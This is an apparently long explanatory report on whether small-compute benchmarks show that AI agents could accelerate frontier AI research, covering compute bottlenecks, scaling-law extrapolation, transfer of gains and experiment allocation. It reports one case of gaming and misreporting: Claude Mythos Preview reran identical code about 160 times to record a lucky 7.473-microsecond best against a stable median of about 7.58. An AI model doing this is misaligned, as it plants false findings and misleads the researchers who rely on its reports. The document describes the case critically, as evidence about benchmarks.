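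A model may get more out of the same GPU budget by reasoning more. In *TasteVal* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had to keep reasoning between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. This raised total cost by 53% and made the model an estimated 1.38 times as compute-efficient. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true effect could be zero or negative.

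Real laboratories probably lie between the two extremes. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answers were 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount. Researchers in the understaffed laboratory could give up most of their GPUs with little effect on their results. In the crowded laboratory, giving up compute would reduce results, so the trade would make sense only if the agents saved compute or improved the choice of experiments. The 30% answer suggests that compute was not a strict bottleneck for the typical respondent, although researchers may also value the agents for making their work more pleasant.

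The wider evidence doesn't settle whether labour can replace compute in AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that labour can readily replace compute in one model of past research, but can hardly replace it at all in a second model that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments.

### How waiting limits the gain from faster work

Waiting for runs to finish can limit research as much as a shortage of chips. If a research cycle, from idea to result, takes ten days, a researcher might work for two of them and wait eight for runs to finish. If AI makes the researcher's work ten times faster, the two days become 0.2 and the cycle takes 8.2 days, which is only 1.22 times as fast. Even if the work took no time, the cycle would still take eight days.

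A cycle with *W* days of waiting and *H* days of work takes *W* + *H*/*s* days when the work becomes *s* times faster. The new length of the original ten-day cycle depends heavily on how those days were divided between waiting and work.

| Waiting, days | Work, days | Cycle with work ten times faster | Speed-up | Speed-up with instant work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.8 days | 3.6 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.5 days | 1.8 | 2 |
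| 8 | 2 | 8.2 days | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Small-compute tasks are designed to give results quickly. An agent that succeeds by making many quick corrections would lose much of that advantage if each result took eight days. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a full training run at the frontier can take three months or more.

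The example assumes that the runs stay the same, but agents may be able to change them. If agents made the experimental code twice as fast, the wait would fall from eight days to four and the whole cycle to 4.2 days. Better analysis might also reduce the number of cycles. A discovery that used to take ten cycles, or 100 days, would take 41 days if it needed only five cycles of 8.2 days each. An agent that watches a run overnight can also stop it when it fails, when the failure might otherwise go unnoticed for two days.

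Researchers can also start other experiments while they wait. This produces more results per month as long as GPUs are free, but it helps less when each experiment depends on the previous result. For the longest runs, Chan and colleagues suggest repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, though they are unsure how far this can go.

### When AI improves only one part of the software

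Progress can also stall because agents are much better at some parts of the research than others. Cunningham and colleagues model this with two parts of the training software, which have efficiencies *A*₁ and *A*₂. AI helps to improve only *A*₂. Efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed, so if the compute costs of the two parts add up, overall efficiency *A* follows from

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂.

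Suppose training takes 100 units of compute, 50 for each part. A tenfold improvement in *A*₂ reduces the second part's compute from 50 units to 5. The total falls to 55, so overall efficiency rises by a factor of about 1.8. Even if the second part needed no compute, the first would still need 50 units, so improving only one part can at most double overall efficiency.

In the model, greater efficiency makes AI more capable, and more capable AI improves *A*₂ faster. This feedback loop can accelerate progress at first. But as *A*₂ improves, the part of the process it affects uses a smaller share of total resources, so each further improvement matters less. At the start, a 1% gain in *A*₂ raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. After the tenfold improvement, the same gain raises it by only 0.09%.

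Whether progress still accelerates depends on three quantities. Let *s* be the second part's share of the total cost. Let *d* be the percentage by which a 1% gain in *A*₂ changes the speed of further improvement directly, as easy ideas run out or new ones open up. Let *f* be the percentage by which a 1% gain in overall efficiency speeds up improvement through more capable AI. For this cost formula, the condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive for accelerating growth in overall efficiency becomes

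*d* + *f* × *s* − (1 − *s*) > 1.

In an invented example with *d* = 0.5 and *f* = 3, *s* starts at 0.5 and the left side of the condition is 1.5, so growth accelerates. The acceleration stops when *s* falls to 0.375. By then *A*₂ has improved by two-thirds, but overall efficiency has risen by only 25%. If *s* falls almost to zero, growth accelerates only if *d* exceeds 2, but Cunningham and colleagues report that the corresponding number is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. They call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt, and it ends unless AI also begins to improve the other part.

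A growth spurt can also end because the improving part reaches its limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a GPU. If kernels are already 50% efficient, they can become at most twice as efficient.

Because of this ceiling, a very large speedup is possible only if the original program runs far below the best possible speed. Claude Mythos Preview made the program in Anthropic's kernel task 399 times as fast, which corresponds to more than 40 hours of expert work on Anthropic's scale. The original program must therefore have run at no more than 1/399 of the best possible speed. A frontier laboratory's training code has much less room for improvement. The pretraining of Olmo 3 reached about 31% of the chips' top speed, so even perfect code would have made it only about 3.2 times as fast.

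The limit of a doubling depends on the assumption that the times for each part add up to the total, but some savings multiply instead. If one change halves the amount of data a model needs and another doubles the speed at which chips process it, training takes a quarter of the time. Slow progress on one part then doesn't limit the gains from the other, although each may have its own limit.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking an improvement takes few resources, as in running trained models more efficiently, and less in designing model architectures, where checking takes many. Small-compute tasks favour improvements that evaluators can check within hours, but Lyu and colleagues note that checking in much real research is resource-intensive and delayed. High scores may therefore come mainly from the parts of research where a burst of rapid progress would end first.

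### Low scores as stronger evidence than high ones

In a small-compute task, the agent has working code, a clear goal and quick feedback. If it fails here despite having enough time and good tools, it is unlikely to manage longer, vaguer projects on its own. If it succeeds, it may still lack other abilities those projects need.

A low score can be stronger evidence than a high one. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of agents capable of autonomous frontier research would get a high score, and so would 40% of agents incapable of it. For someone who starts out thinking an agent has a 50% chance of being capable, a high score raises that chance to 70%, and a low score lowers it to 8%.

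Faster progress also requires that the laboratory is limited more by labour than by compute, and that small-scale findings hold in large runs. If each condition independently had a 60% chance of being true, the 70% would fall to 25%. A high score makes acceleration more plausible, but most of the support for it still has to come from other sources.

In earlier reports, Anthropic treated failure on its research tasks as evidence that a model lacked abilities it would probably need to accelerate research. Claude Mythos Preview then passed, on every task, the level that Anthropic equates with eight hours of expert work. Anthropic stopped treating the results as evidence that its models fall short, but it did not conclude that the model could do the research. It judged that the model "does not seem close to being able to substitute" for its research staff, especially senior ones.

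That judgement came from one Anthropic official, who relied on conversations with employees and observation of their work, so outsiders can hardly check it. But some published examples show how a model can be good at raising a score and poor at research. During one optimisation job, Claude Mythos Preview ran about 160 additional experiments, mostly on identical code, to get a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although its notes gave a stable median of about 7.58. A benchmark that counts the best run would reward this behaviour, even though it creates a false finding in research.

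A low score is strong evidence about autonomous research but much weaker evidence about AI that assists people. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 agents completed on their own only 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours, but its researchers would still have given up a good deal of compute to keep them. An agent that fails at whole projects could still speed up a laboratory, because a person can give it the parts it does well, notice its mistakes and finish the rest.

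A high score deserves more weight when the task closely resembles a real problem at a frontier lab. If an agent speeds up the code a company uses to serve its models, it frees chips immediately, and nobody has to extrapolate from a small model to a large one.

### When a low score has another cause

A badly designed harness can make a low score misleading, as can a small token budget, early stopping or poor instructions. The harness, or scaffold, is the software that lets a model run programs and organises its work. In *DeltaML-Bench* (2026), where agents try to improve on published machine-learning results, a different harness raised GPT-5's success rate from 9.4% to 33.9% with the same time allowance. The results for Claude were more mixed. In Anthropic's kernel task, an experimental harness more than doubled Claude Opus 4.6's best speed-up, from 190 to 427 times, so a test with only the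 standard harness would have greatly underestimated the model.

Anthropic also found that its own tests had limited some models to 200,000 tokens of context (the text a model can take into account at once), although the models could handle a million. It repeated the tests for Claude Opus 4.6, and the corrections did not change its conclusions. An outside group tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on an unpublished machine-learning task, and the model found four of five key insights. The group had so little time that Anthropic treats the results as a lower bound.

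Low scores also become outdated quickly. OpenAI's estimated success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October, so a failure in the spring is weak evidence of what agents could do by the end of the year. A model that scores low in one area may also be very strong in another. Anthropic considers it possible, though unlikely, that a model could greatly accelerate research through a few extreme specialised abilities without being able to replace most researchers.

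Evaluators can test for some of these causes by giving agents more resources. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a trial in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to investigate the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had spent less than half of their budget for model use and stopped hours before the deadline, so a larger budget would probably not have helped. They had also dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day. The trial covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, but poor judgement is a more likely explanation for these results than a lack of resources.

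## Whether findings from small runs hold in large ones

A discovery from a small experiment speeds up frontier research only if it still helps in a large training run. Researchers usually express the value of a new method as its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed for the same result. If the old method needs 15 units of compute and the new one needs 10, the gain is 1.5.

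Suppose a method has a gain of 1.5 in a proxy run. Under full transfer, it has the same gain in a frontier run. Under reduced transfer, the gain shrinks, perhaps to 1.1, but the new method still ranks above the old one. Under reversed transfer, the gain falls below 1, and the laboratory would do better with the old method. Gains can also grow with scale. The ranking then holds, but the proxy run understates the method's value.

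A training run that costs $100 million with the old method would cost $67 million with a gain of 1.5, $91 million with a gain of 1.1, and $111 million with a gain of 0.9. A laboratory can choose the better of two methods if it knows only how they rank at full size, but it also needs a rough idea of the gain to judge whether a method is worth weeks of engineering.

### How researchers extrapolate

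One small comparison can't show how a gain changes with scale, so researchers train a ladder of models, each larger than the last. They then fit a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's loss to the compute used to train it. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text. A common form is

*L* = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−α),

where *L* is the loss and *C* is the compute. *E* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate *A* and α from the ladder and use the equation to predict the loss of a much larger run.

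The exponent α determines how well a gain transfers. If two methods have the same α and the same *E*, the gain is the same at every scale. Otherwise, it changes in proportion to

*C*^(1 − α_old/α_new),

where *C* is the compute used with the old method. The gain grows with scale if the new method has the larger α, and shrinks if it has the smaller one.

Even a tiny difference in α matters over a long extrapolation. In a hypothetical example, the old method has an α of 0.050, while the new one has an α of 0.049 and a gain of 1.3 on one GPU. With 14 million times as much compute, the gap between a day on one GPU and Grok 4's training run, the gain would fall to 0.93. A ladder of small models could easily miss a difference of 0.001 in α.

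The comparison also has to use suitable hyperparameters at each size, meaning settings such as the learning rate that researchers choose before training. The best learning rate for a small model is usually too high for a large one, and trying dozens of values at full size takes too much compute. In 2022, researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI published a partial solution called maximal update parametrisation (muP). It adjusts each layer's initial parameters and learning rate to the layer's width, so that a training step changes the layer's output by a similar amount in narrow and wide models. With the common optimiser Adam, for example, a model 32 times as wide uses one thirty-second of the learning rate in its hidden layers. Researchers can then tune a narrow model and reuse its settings in a wider one, although muP doesn't determine how every other setting should change with more data or longer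 training.

Extrapolating from a ladder can also produce the wrong answer. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan used scaling laws to recommend how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that this recommendation gave too little weight to data. Their rule, named after their model Chinchilla, increases parameters and data in equal proportion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites later work that traced Kaplan's error partly to the small size of the models in the ladder.

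Gundlach and colleagues also derive a formula for the gain from switching from Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, which takes less than a day on one H100, the gain factor is about 1.0, or no gain. It is 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP and about 7 at 10²³. A direct comparison of the two rules on one GPU would therefore have shown almost no difference. The formula assumes that the Chinchilla law is correct and that developers would otherwise have followed Kaplan's rule exactly, which is uncertain for many models.

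### Faster progress at larger scale

Gundlach and colleagues mainly wanted to find out where past progress in algorithms came from. An earlier statistical analysis of hundreds of language models had estimated that pretraining became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tried to account for that figure by testing individual innovations.

The researchers changed one component at a time in a small transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and measured how much compute it needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The researchers then combined all the improvements they had tested, including the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. Together, the improvements cut compute by a factor of 7.9, although the individual gains multiplied to 21.7. Adding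 rough estimates from other studies for better data and other untested innovations raised the total to about 76, still far short of 22,000.

To see whether larger models benefited more, the researchers trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The fitted α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to get within 3.4 units of the irreducible loss *E*, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5 units. By the formula above, this ratio nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute increases tenfold.

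Other changes gave about the same gain at every size tested. A modern transformer and one with components from around 2017 had similar exponents, 0.093 and 0.089, and using the Adam optimiser instead of the older SGD also made little difference to the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat these gains as independent of scale. This is reasonable over the range they tested, but if the small difference between the two transformers' exponents is real, the modern one's gain would almost double between 10¹⁶ FLOP and the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP that they take as typical of 2023.

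At that 2023 level of compute, the researchers extrapolate a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012. The switch from the LSTM to the transformer contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule a factor of 3.7, and everything else together a factor of 2.6. They estimate that the gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP may have been only 20-fold over about a decade.

The yearly rates depend on the version of the study and on what counts as small. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the result as 1.5-fold growth a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from an earlier version of the study and holds compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

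| Source of the rates | Yearly growth at fixed small compute | Yearly growth as frontier compute rises |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' summary | 1.5-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, later figures | about 1.3-fold | 2.1-fold |
| Forethought, from earlier figures | about 1.9-fold | about 3.3-fold |

In all three rows, efficiency takes roughly two to three times as long to double at small scale as at the frontier. This gap could exist even if laboratories made no more discoveries at the frontier, because an old discovery can become more valuable when developers apply it to larger runs. That part of the measured progress would stop if total compute stopped growing.

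### How far to trust the extrapolation

The study's final experiments took only three days on eight V100s, an Nvidia chip two generations older than the H100. Epoch AI criticises the extrapolation across about five orders of magnitude and points out that the way the gain grows with scale might change at larger scales.

The estimate is very sensitive to the exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. Better tuning of the LSTMs could also reduce the difference, since researchers have spent far more effort on learning to scale transformers.

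The 22,000-fold figure that the study tries to explain could also be about ten times too high, according to a critique that Gundlach and colleagues cite, because models trained with more compute tend to use better algorithms. Much of the progress may also have come from better training data, which the study did not test. Epoch AI considers both data quality and scale important, and notes that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute.

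Other evidence suggests that the study understates the effect of scale. The study assigns a constant 2-fold gain to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. Forethought cites one estimate of a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another of a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. These estimates differ considerably, but in both, the gain grows with compute. A comment on MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a post about the study, adds that comparisons will understate the gain unless each design is trained on the amount of data that suits it.

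There is therefore fairly strong evidence that some gains grow with scale, but how large they are at the frontier is very uncertain. If an agent working on one GPU finds improvements of this kind, its benchmark score may understate their value to a laboratory.

### Whether small runs can identify large gains

The study's results do not rule out making discoveries with small runs. Small experiments can be enough if they show which methods will work at full size, even if they misjudge how much those methods will help. Three of the best-known advances in language models support this view: the transformer, mixture-of-experts models, and multi-query attention, which makes trained transformers more efficient to run. All three first appeared in papers whose experiments were tiny by current standards.

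One published version of this argument puts the final runs in those papers at about 10¹⁹ FLOP and equates that with roughly an hour on an H100. A run of that size would take 2.8 hours at the H100's 16-bit peak of 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour, and about seven hours at 40% utilisation. The correction hardly weakens the argument, since seven hours on one GPU still fits within a small-compute task and Grok 4's training run took about 50 million times as much compute as one of those runs.

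Gundlach and colleagues' measurements of the transformer also support the argument. Its advantage was already almost eightfold in runs of about 10¹⁵ FLOP, which take an H100 a few seconds at 40% utilisation, so researchers could have noticed it without a large run. However, these were modern transformers with carefully chosen learning rates, and a researcher trying the design for the first time might have got a weaker result.

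Researchers could predict the benefit of multi-query attention by calculation. When a transformer generates text, it stores data about every earlier token for each of its attention heads, the parts that relate tokens to one another. In multi-query attention, all the heads share one set of this data, so a model with 64 heads stores 1/64 as much. Measuring only training loss would not reveal this benefit at any model size.

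However, these three examples are not a representative sample. They are famous because they worked, and large improvements are easier to find in small runs than modest improvements are. The versions that laboratories use today probably also depend on later experiments with more compute. The examples show that researchers can find important methods with small runs, but not how many promising results from small runs later failed.

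Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations tried at OpenAI "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." He is much better placed to know this than outside researchers, but in the quoted remark he doesn't give a failure rate or the size of the original tests.

Gundlach and colleagues raise the opposite problem, that some methods might harm small models and help large ones. A researcher with one GPU would discard such a method unless a ladder of increasingly large runs showed its disadvantage shrinking. More compute could make these methods easier to find. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the transformer, even a badly built one would be an obvious improvement over the LSTM at today's scale. Researchers would then depend less on good judgement about small differences.

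### Optimisers and training data

Optimisers are a useful test because researchers have proposed many replacements for AdamW, the standard one, and often claim that they make pretraining 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compares optimisers on models with up to 1.2 billion parameters, using four amounts of data for each size. Some new optimisers were 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with fewer than a billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

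This is reduced transfer, and it appears at model sizes just beyond what a typical small-compute task can train. At 20 tokens per parameter, roughly what the Chinchilla rule recommends, one H100 can train a model with about 540 million parameters in a day. The 1.2-billion-parameter model would take about five days. An agent limited to one GPU for a day would therefore test an optimiser on models in the size range where it looks best.

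The advantage would soon disappear if the decline continued, but it could also level off at a small, still valuable gain. A 1.1-times speed-up on a $100 million training run would save about $9 million. Part of the ranking also held up, with optimisers that treat a layer's parameters as a matrix consistently beating those that adjust each parameter separately.

Some claimed speed-ups were never real, even in small models. In one widely used training recipe for a model with 100 million parameters, better tuning of AdamW, the old optimiser, could alone double the speed of pretraining. A new optimiser can therefore look twice as good as AdamW only because the researchers used a poor learning rate for AdamW. When such a gain disappears in a larger, better-tuned run, the cause is the poor tuning in the original comparison, not the change of scale.

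For a developer choosing training data, knowing which collection of text is best usually matters more than knowing the exact gain. For *DataDecide* (2025), researchers pretrained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 collections. They measured how often results from the small models correctly predicted which of two collections would give better results at 1 billion parameters.

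The compute needed for a reliable prediction depended on the benchmark. Results on MMLU and ARC, two sets of exam-style questions, took much less compute to predict than results on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a text. Results on some benchmarks, such as SocialIQA, which covers everyday social situations, were hard to predict at every size. A laboratory could therefore trust small runs more for some capabilities than for others.

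The largest models in *DataDecide* have a billion parameters, and training one on 100 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/800,000 of Grok 4's training compute. Successful predictions for models of this size are encouraging, but they don't show how many times larger the target run could be before the predictions fail. In economic models of AI research, this limit is called the extrapolation factor.

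The ranking of data choices can also reverse between small and large runs. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found that removing low-quality text helps when compute is scarce but hurts when there is enough of it. This is probably because a small run uses only a fraction of the available text and benefits from getting the best part. A very large run may exhaust the best text and then learn more from the rest than from repeating what it has already seen.

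Reinforcement learning may work only once a model has a minimum level of ability. If a model gets 64 attempts at each problem and succeeds on one attempt in ten, it will solve each problem about six times. If it succeeds on one attempt in 100,000, there will almost never be a success to reinforce. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, however useful it later became.

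Small-compute tasks can partly avoid this problem by starting from an already pretrained model. In the Sokoban task, for example, the agent worked with a 3-billion-parameter model that had taken far more compute to pretrain than the task allowed. Even a small experiment can then test a new training method on a model above the minimum level of ability.

### When agents make the discovery

The same problems affect improvements that agents find, and some may be worse because agents can try so many changes. Suppose an agent tests 100 changes that have no real effect, and random variation between runs has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. On average, the best of the 100 will appear to improve accuracy by about 1.25 points. If the laboratory tries this change in a large run, it will find no benefit. Repeating the small experiment a few times would have revealed the mistake with much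 less compute.

Whether a finding holds in a large run also depends on the kind of change. In the benchmark by Chi and colleagues, about half of the submissions changed only settings such as the learning rate, which usually need adjusting for a larger model. A laboratory couldn't simply copy those settings from a small run into a large one, but it could still benefit from an agent that tunes each new model well.

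A laboratory also cannot expect the gains from many agents to multiply. If they did, ten separate improvements of 10% would raise efficiency 2.6-fold. But in the earlier figures that Forethought reports from the study of algorithmic progress, a set of improvements to the transformer gave a combined gain of 1.3-fold, while multiplying the individual gains had predicted 3.5-fold. Several of the changes may fix the same weakness, so making one leaves less for the others to improve.

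A case study shows more directly how an agent handles a change of scale. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), one agent worked for about ten weeks on an unusual design for an image classifier. It chose and ran around 100 experiments one after another, using about 2,400 GPU-hours in total. If a change improved accuracy, the agent kept it and built on it; otherwise, it went back to the previous version.

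The agent first worked on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, where its model grew from 1.7 million to about 5.8 million parameters. It later moved to a 22-million-parameter model on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Three training choices that had seemed right for the smaller model were wrong for the larger one.

| Change to training | Effect on accuracy, 5.8M model on CIFAR-10 | Effect on accuracy, 22M model on CIFAR-100 |
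|---|---|---|
| Add mixup, which blends pairs of training images | −0.68 points | +0.77 points |
| Add label smoothing, which makes the training labels less certain | −0.13 points | +0.30 points |
| Remove drop-path, which randomly skips parts of the network | +0.46 points | −0.60 points |

The agent reused its old settings on the new model without flagging that they might no longer be suitable. It began rechecking them only after the researchers told it to retune the training recipe, and it needed several experiments to recover.

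Model size may not have caused these reversals, because the dataset changed at the same time. Both datasets have 50,000 training images, so CIFAR-100 has only 500 per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. Techniques that discourage a model from memorising its examples could help more on CIFAR-100 for that reason alone. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute the reversals of mixup and label smoothing to the larger number of classes, and only the reversal of drop-path to model size. Testing the small model on CIFAR-100 and the large one on CIFAR-10 would have separated the effect of model size from that of the dataset.

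Some of the effects may be noise. The researchers report a single long programme and don't know how much results vary between runs. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the 0.13-point effect of label smoothing amounts to 13 images. Training length and other parts of the procedure also differed somewhat between phases.

At least one finding carried over from CIFAR-100 to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. At a fixed number of parameters, deeper models beat wider ones on both datasets. The design that the agent had developed on CIFAR-100 also worked reasonably well on ImageNet, reaching 79.0% accuracy after full training. Further improvement was harder on ImageNet. The agent kept only two of 18 changes, which together raised accuracy by 0.26 points in shorter training runs, and the improved model had 20% more parameters.

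The case study does show that an agent can treat a local result as a general one. This failure matters whether the result stops holding because of a larger model or a different dataset, since a frontier run usually changes both. It could also be easy to correct. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest recording the conditions under which each finding held and automatically retesting the most important findings when those conditions change.

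Such a retest is quick at the scale of their study, where the median run took about two and a half hours. A laboratory could retest only a small fraction of its agents' discoveries if each retest were 1% of the size of Grok 4's training run.

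## Choosing experiments when compute is scarce

Researchers with a limited compute budget have to choose which ideas to test, how large a model to use and how long to train it. They also decide whether to stop an experiment early and whether its result justifies a larger run.

To allocate scarce compute well, a laboratory needs to know how far it can trust small experiments. Suppose it has 100 ideas, of which ten would really help, and enough compute for ten full-size tests. If it tests ten ideas chosen at random, it finds one good idea on average. It could instead use half its compute for small runs of all 100 ideas, each needing a twentieth of the compute of a full-size test. If good ideas pass the small test 80% of the time and bad ones 10% of the time, about 17 ideas pass, eight of them good. The remaining compute is enough for full-size tests of five of these, which find 2.4 good ideas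 on average. But if the small runs don't help predict full-size results, those five tests find only half a good idea on average, fewer than the laboratory would have found without the small runs.

### Making compute scarce on one GPU

A task hardly tests an agent's ability to choose experiments if feedback is quick and takes little compute. In the Sokoban task, the agent could measure its results on the public puzzles any number of times within its four hours. An agent that picks a bad idea there loses a few minutes and tries another. If it has time to try all its ideas, it doesn't need to know which is the most promising.

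Compute is scarce whenever a researcher has more worthwhile experiments than the budget allows. Evaluators can create that situation on a single GPU, so if a small-compute benchmark doesn't make compute scarce, the cause is its generous budget rather than its small hardware. Large laboratories face scarcity too. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) notes that unlimited compute exists only in theory, so researchers have to decide how to divide any real budget.

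*RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) makes compute scarce by giving the agent a budget, usually $500, to improve a language model and the software around it. The agent pays for generating data, training and evaluation from this budget. It can check its balance at any time, and when the money runs out, any training run in progress stops. Doubling the budget to $1,000 improved the result in three of the four combinations of agent and benchmark tested, so the $500 limit probably held the agents back.

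*SlowLab* (2026) gives agents a year of experiments that they cannot undo. Three language models finished well below an optimisation program built with knowledge of the field, but they were small, fast models. One had its reasoning switched off, and another could use only 1,024 tokens for reasoning.

### Four model sizes and one budget

Lyu and colleagues ran the most direct test of allocation in AI research, using five language-model pretraining tasks from MLS-Bench. Depending on the task, agents tried to improve the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule, the feed-forward part of a transformer, the layout and normalisation of its blocks, or an attention mechanism designed to use less compute on long texts.

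Under the benchmark's normal rules, an agent can train the full 345-million-parameter model three times. For this experiment, the researchers turned the compute of the first two runs into a budget that the agent could divide as it liked. They measured compute as parameters multiplied by training tokens. For each test, the agent chose a model with 51, 124, 199 or 345 million parameters and the number of tokens to train it on. It could take up to 50 actions, including up to 20 tests.

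The number of tests that the budget pays for depends heavily on these choices.

| Parameters | Tests with as many tokens as a full run | Tests with tokens reduced in proportion to model size |
|---|---|---|
| 51 million | 13 | 91, but the rules allow only 20 |
| 124 million | 5 | 15 |
| 199 million | 3 | 6 |
| 345 million | 2 | 2 |

An agent could, for example, try ten ideas on the smallest model, test the best five at 124 million parameters, and still have enough compute left for one full run.

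Models generally performed worse than under the normal rules. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of its budget. Claude Opus 4.6 used its budget heavily, at an accelerating rate, and still did worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus used theirs at a roughly steady rate and did not improve.

This is surprising because the agents could have copied the normal rules by spending the whole budget on two full runs, so the extra options should not have hurt an agent that chose well. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the agents lacked the judgment to choose informative experiments and turn the results into evidence. Results from the small models may also have misled them, since an idea that helps at 51 million parameters may not help at 345 million, but choosing experiments well includes allowing for that risk.

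The evidence is thin, however. If each of the five models had been equally likely to improve or get worse, at least four would have got worse about 19% of the time. The experiment also compares the agents' results with their own results under other rules, not with those of people who had the same budget. All five models date from early 2026 or before, so the result may not hold for newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

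### Picking ideas, repeating tests and stopping runs

Researchers have tested newer models on individual parts of this skill. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, each model proposed five low-compute follow-up experiments and ranked them before any ran. A separate agent then attempted every experiment, using one A100 GPU for at most 45 minutes. This separated the quality of the proposing model's choices from its programming skill.

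Of the 415 proposals, AI auditors judged 194 to be sound, valuable and new. The agents' first choices matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks would have. But Kanke found no evidence that these choices were better than the experiments the agents had written down first. That comparison may be a little harsh, because an agent may well write down its best idea first. The agents also knew that all five experiments would run, so a bad ranking had no consequences.

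*AI Research Preference Models* (2026) finds that longer pilot experiments can add little accuracy for the extra time they take. An agent that ran five-minute pilots picked the better candidate 78.5% of the time. Accuracy rose to 82.8% with 30-minute pilots and 84.0% with four-hour pilots, so 48 times as much time added only 5.5 percentage points. An agent that always ran the longest pilot its compute budget allowed would test far fewer ideas for little benefit.

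A developer with good records can choose the size of its proxy runs by rule. *Predictable Scaling* (2026) describes a procedure in which the developer tests various kinds of proxy run on past changes whose full-size effects are known, then uses the most accurate kind that fits the budget. This reduced compute by 79% to 88% on two models that rank content for recommendation.

Repeating an experiment uses compute that could have tested something new, but without repeats, a lucky result can look like a discovery. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave five language models a fixed number of noisy measurements to find the best candidate. On an artificial problem, one model relied too heavily on single readings, and all five made a worse final choice than a simple scripted strategy. Other models repeated measurements too often because they ran short of new candidates. Giving the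 models a list of untried candidates reduced the repeats, and two models then made much better choices on real protein data. The models had no tools and no memory beyond the history in each prompt, so a full research agent might do better.

Stopping early saves compute only if the beginning of a run predicts its end. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave language models the first 20% of 682 real training runs, along with the settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest. Repeating the last observed value scores 0, and a perfect forecast scores 1. On smooth loss curves, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66, barely above the 0.62 of the best curve-fitting program. On the noisier rewards from reinforcement learning, the best language model scored 0.43, and the best curve-fitting program in the main comparison scored 0.13.

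Such forecasts could save a lot of compute. In a pilot study, Zhao and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts to pick one run to continue from each group of related pretraining runs. In two comparisons, the chosen runs ended close to the best final loss while using 33.5% and 42.6% less training budget than a strategy of keeping the current leaders. However, no method could reliably predict which runs would fail.

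### Busy GPUs doing unneeded work

Zhao and colleagues note that today's agents train every run to completion. *ComputeWise* measures how much GPU time this wastes, counting time as wasted if the chip is idle or doing work that isn't needed for the answer. The usual measure, the share of time that GPUs are busy, doesn't distinguish needed work from unneeded work.

In one task, the agent had four simulated GPUs and had to find which of nine optimisers was fast enough and reached a lower loss than a baseline. It could have ruled out eight of them within the first half hour of training, but Claude Opus 5.5 trained all nine to the end, in 50 runs. It got the right answer and kept the GPUs busy 93% of the time, but it took 19 hours, while a careful schedule takes four hours. At cloud prices, the GPU time would have cost about $520, compared with about $2 for the model's tokens.

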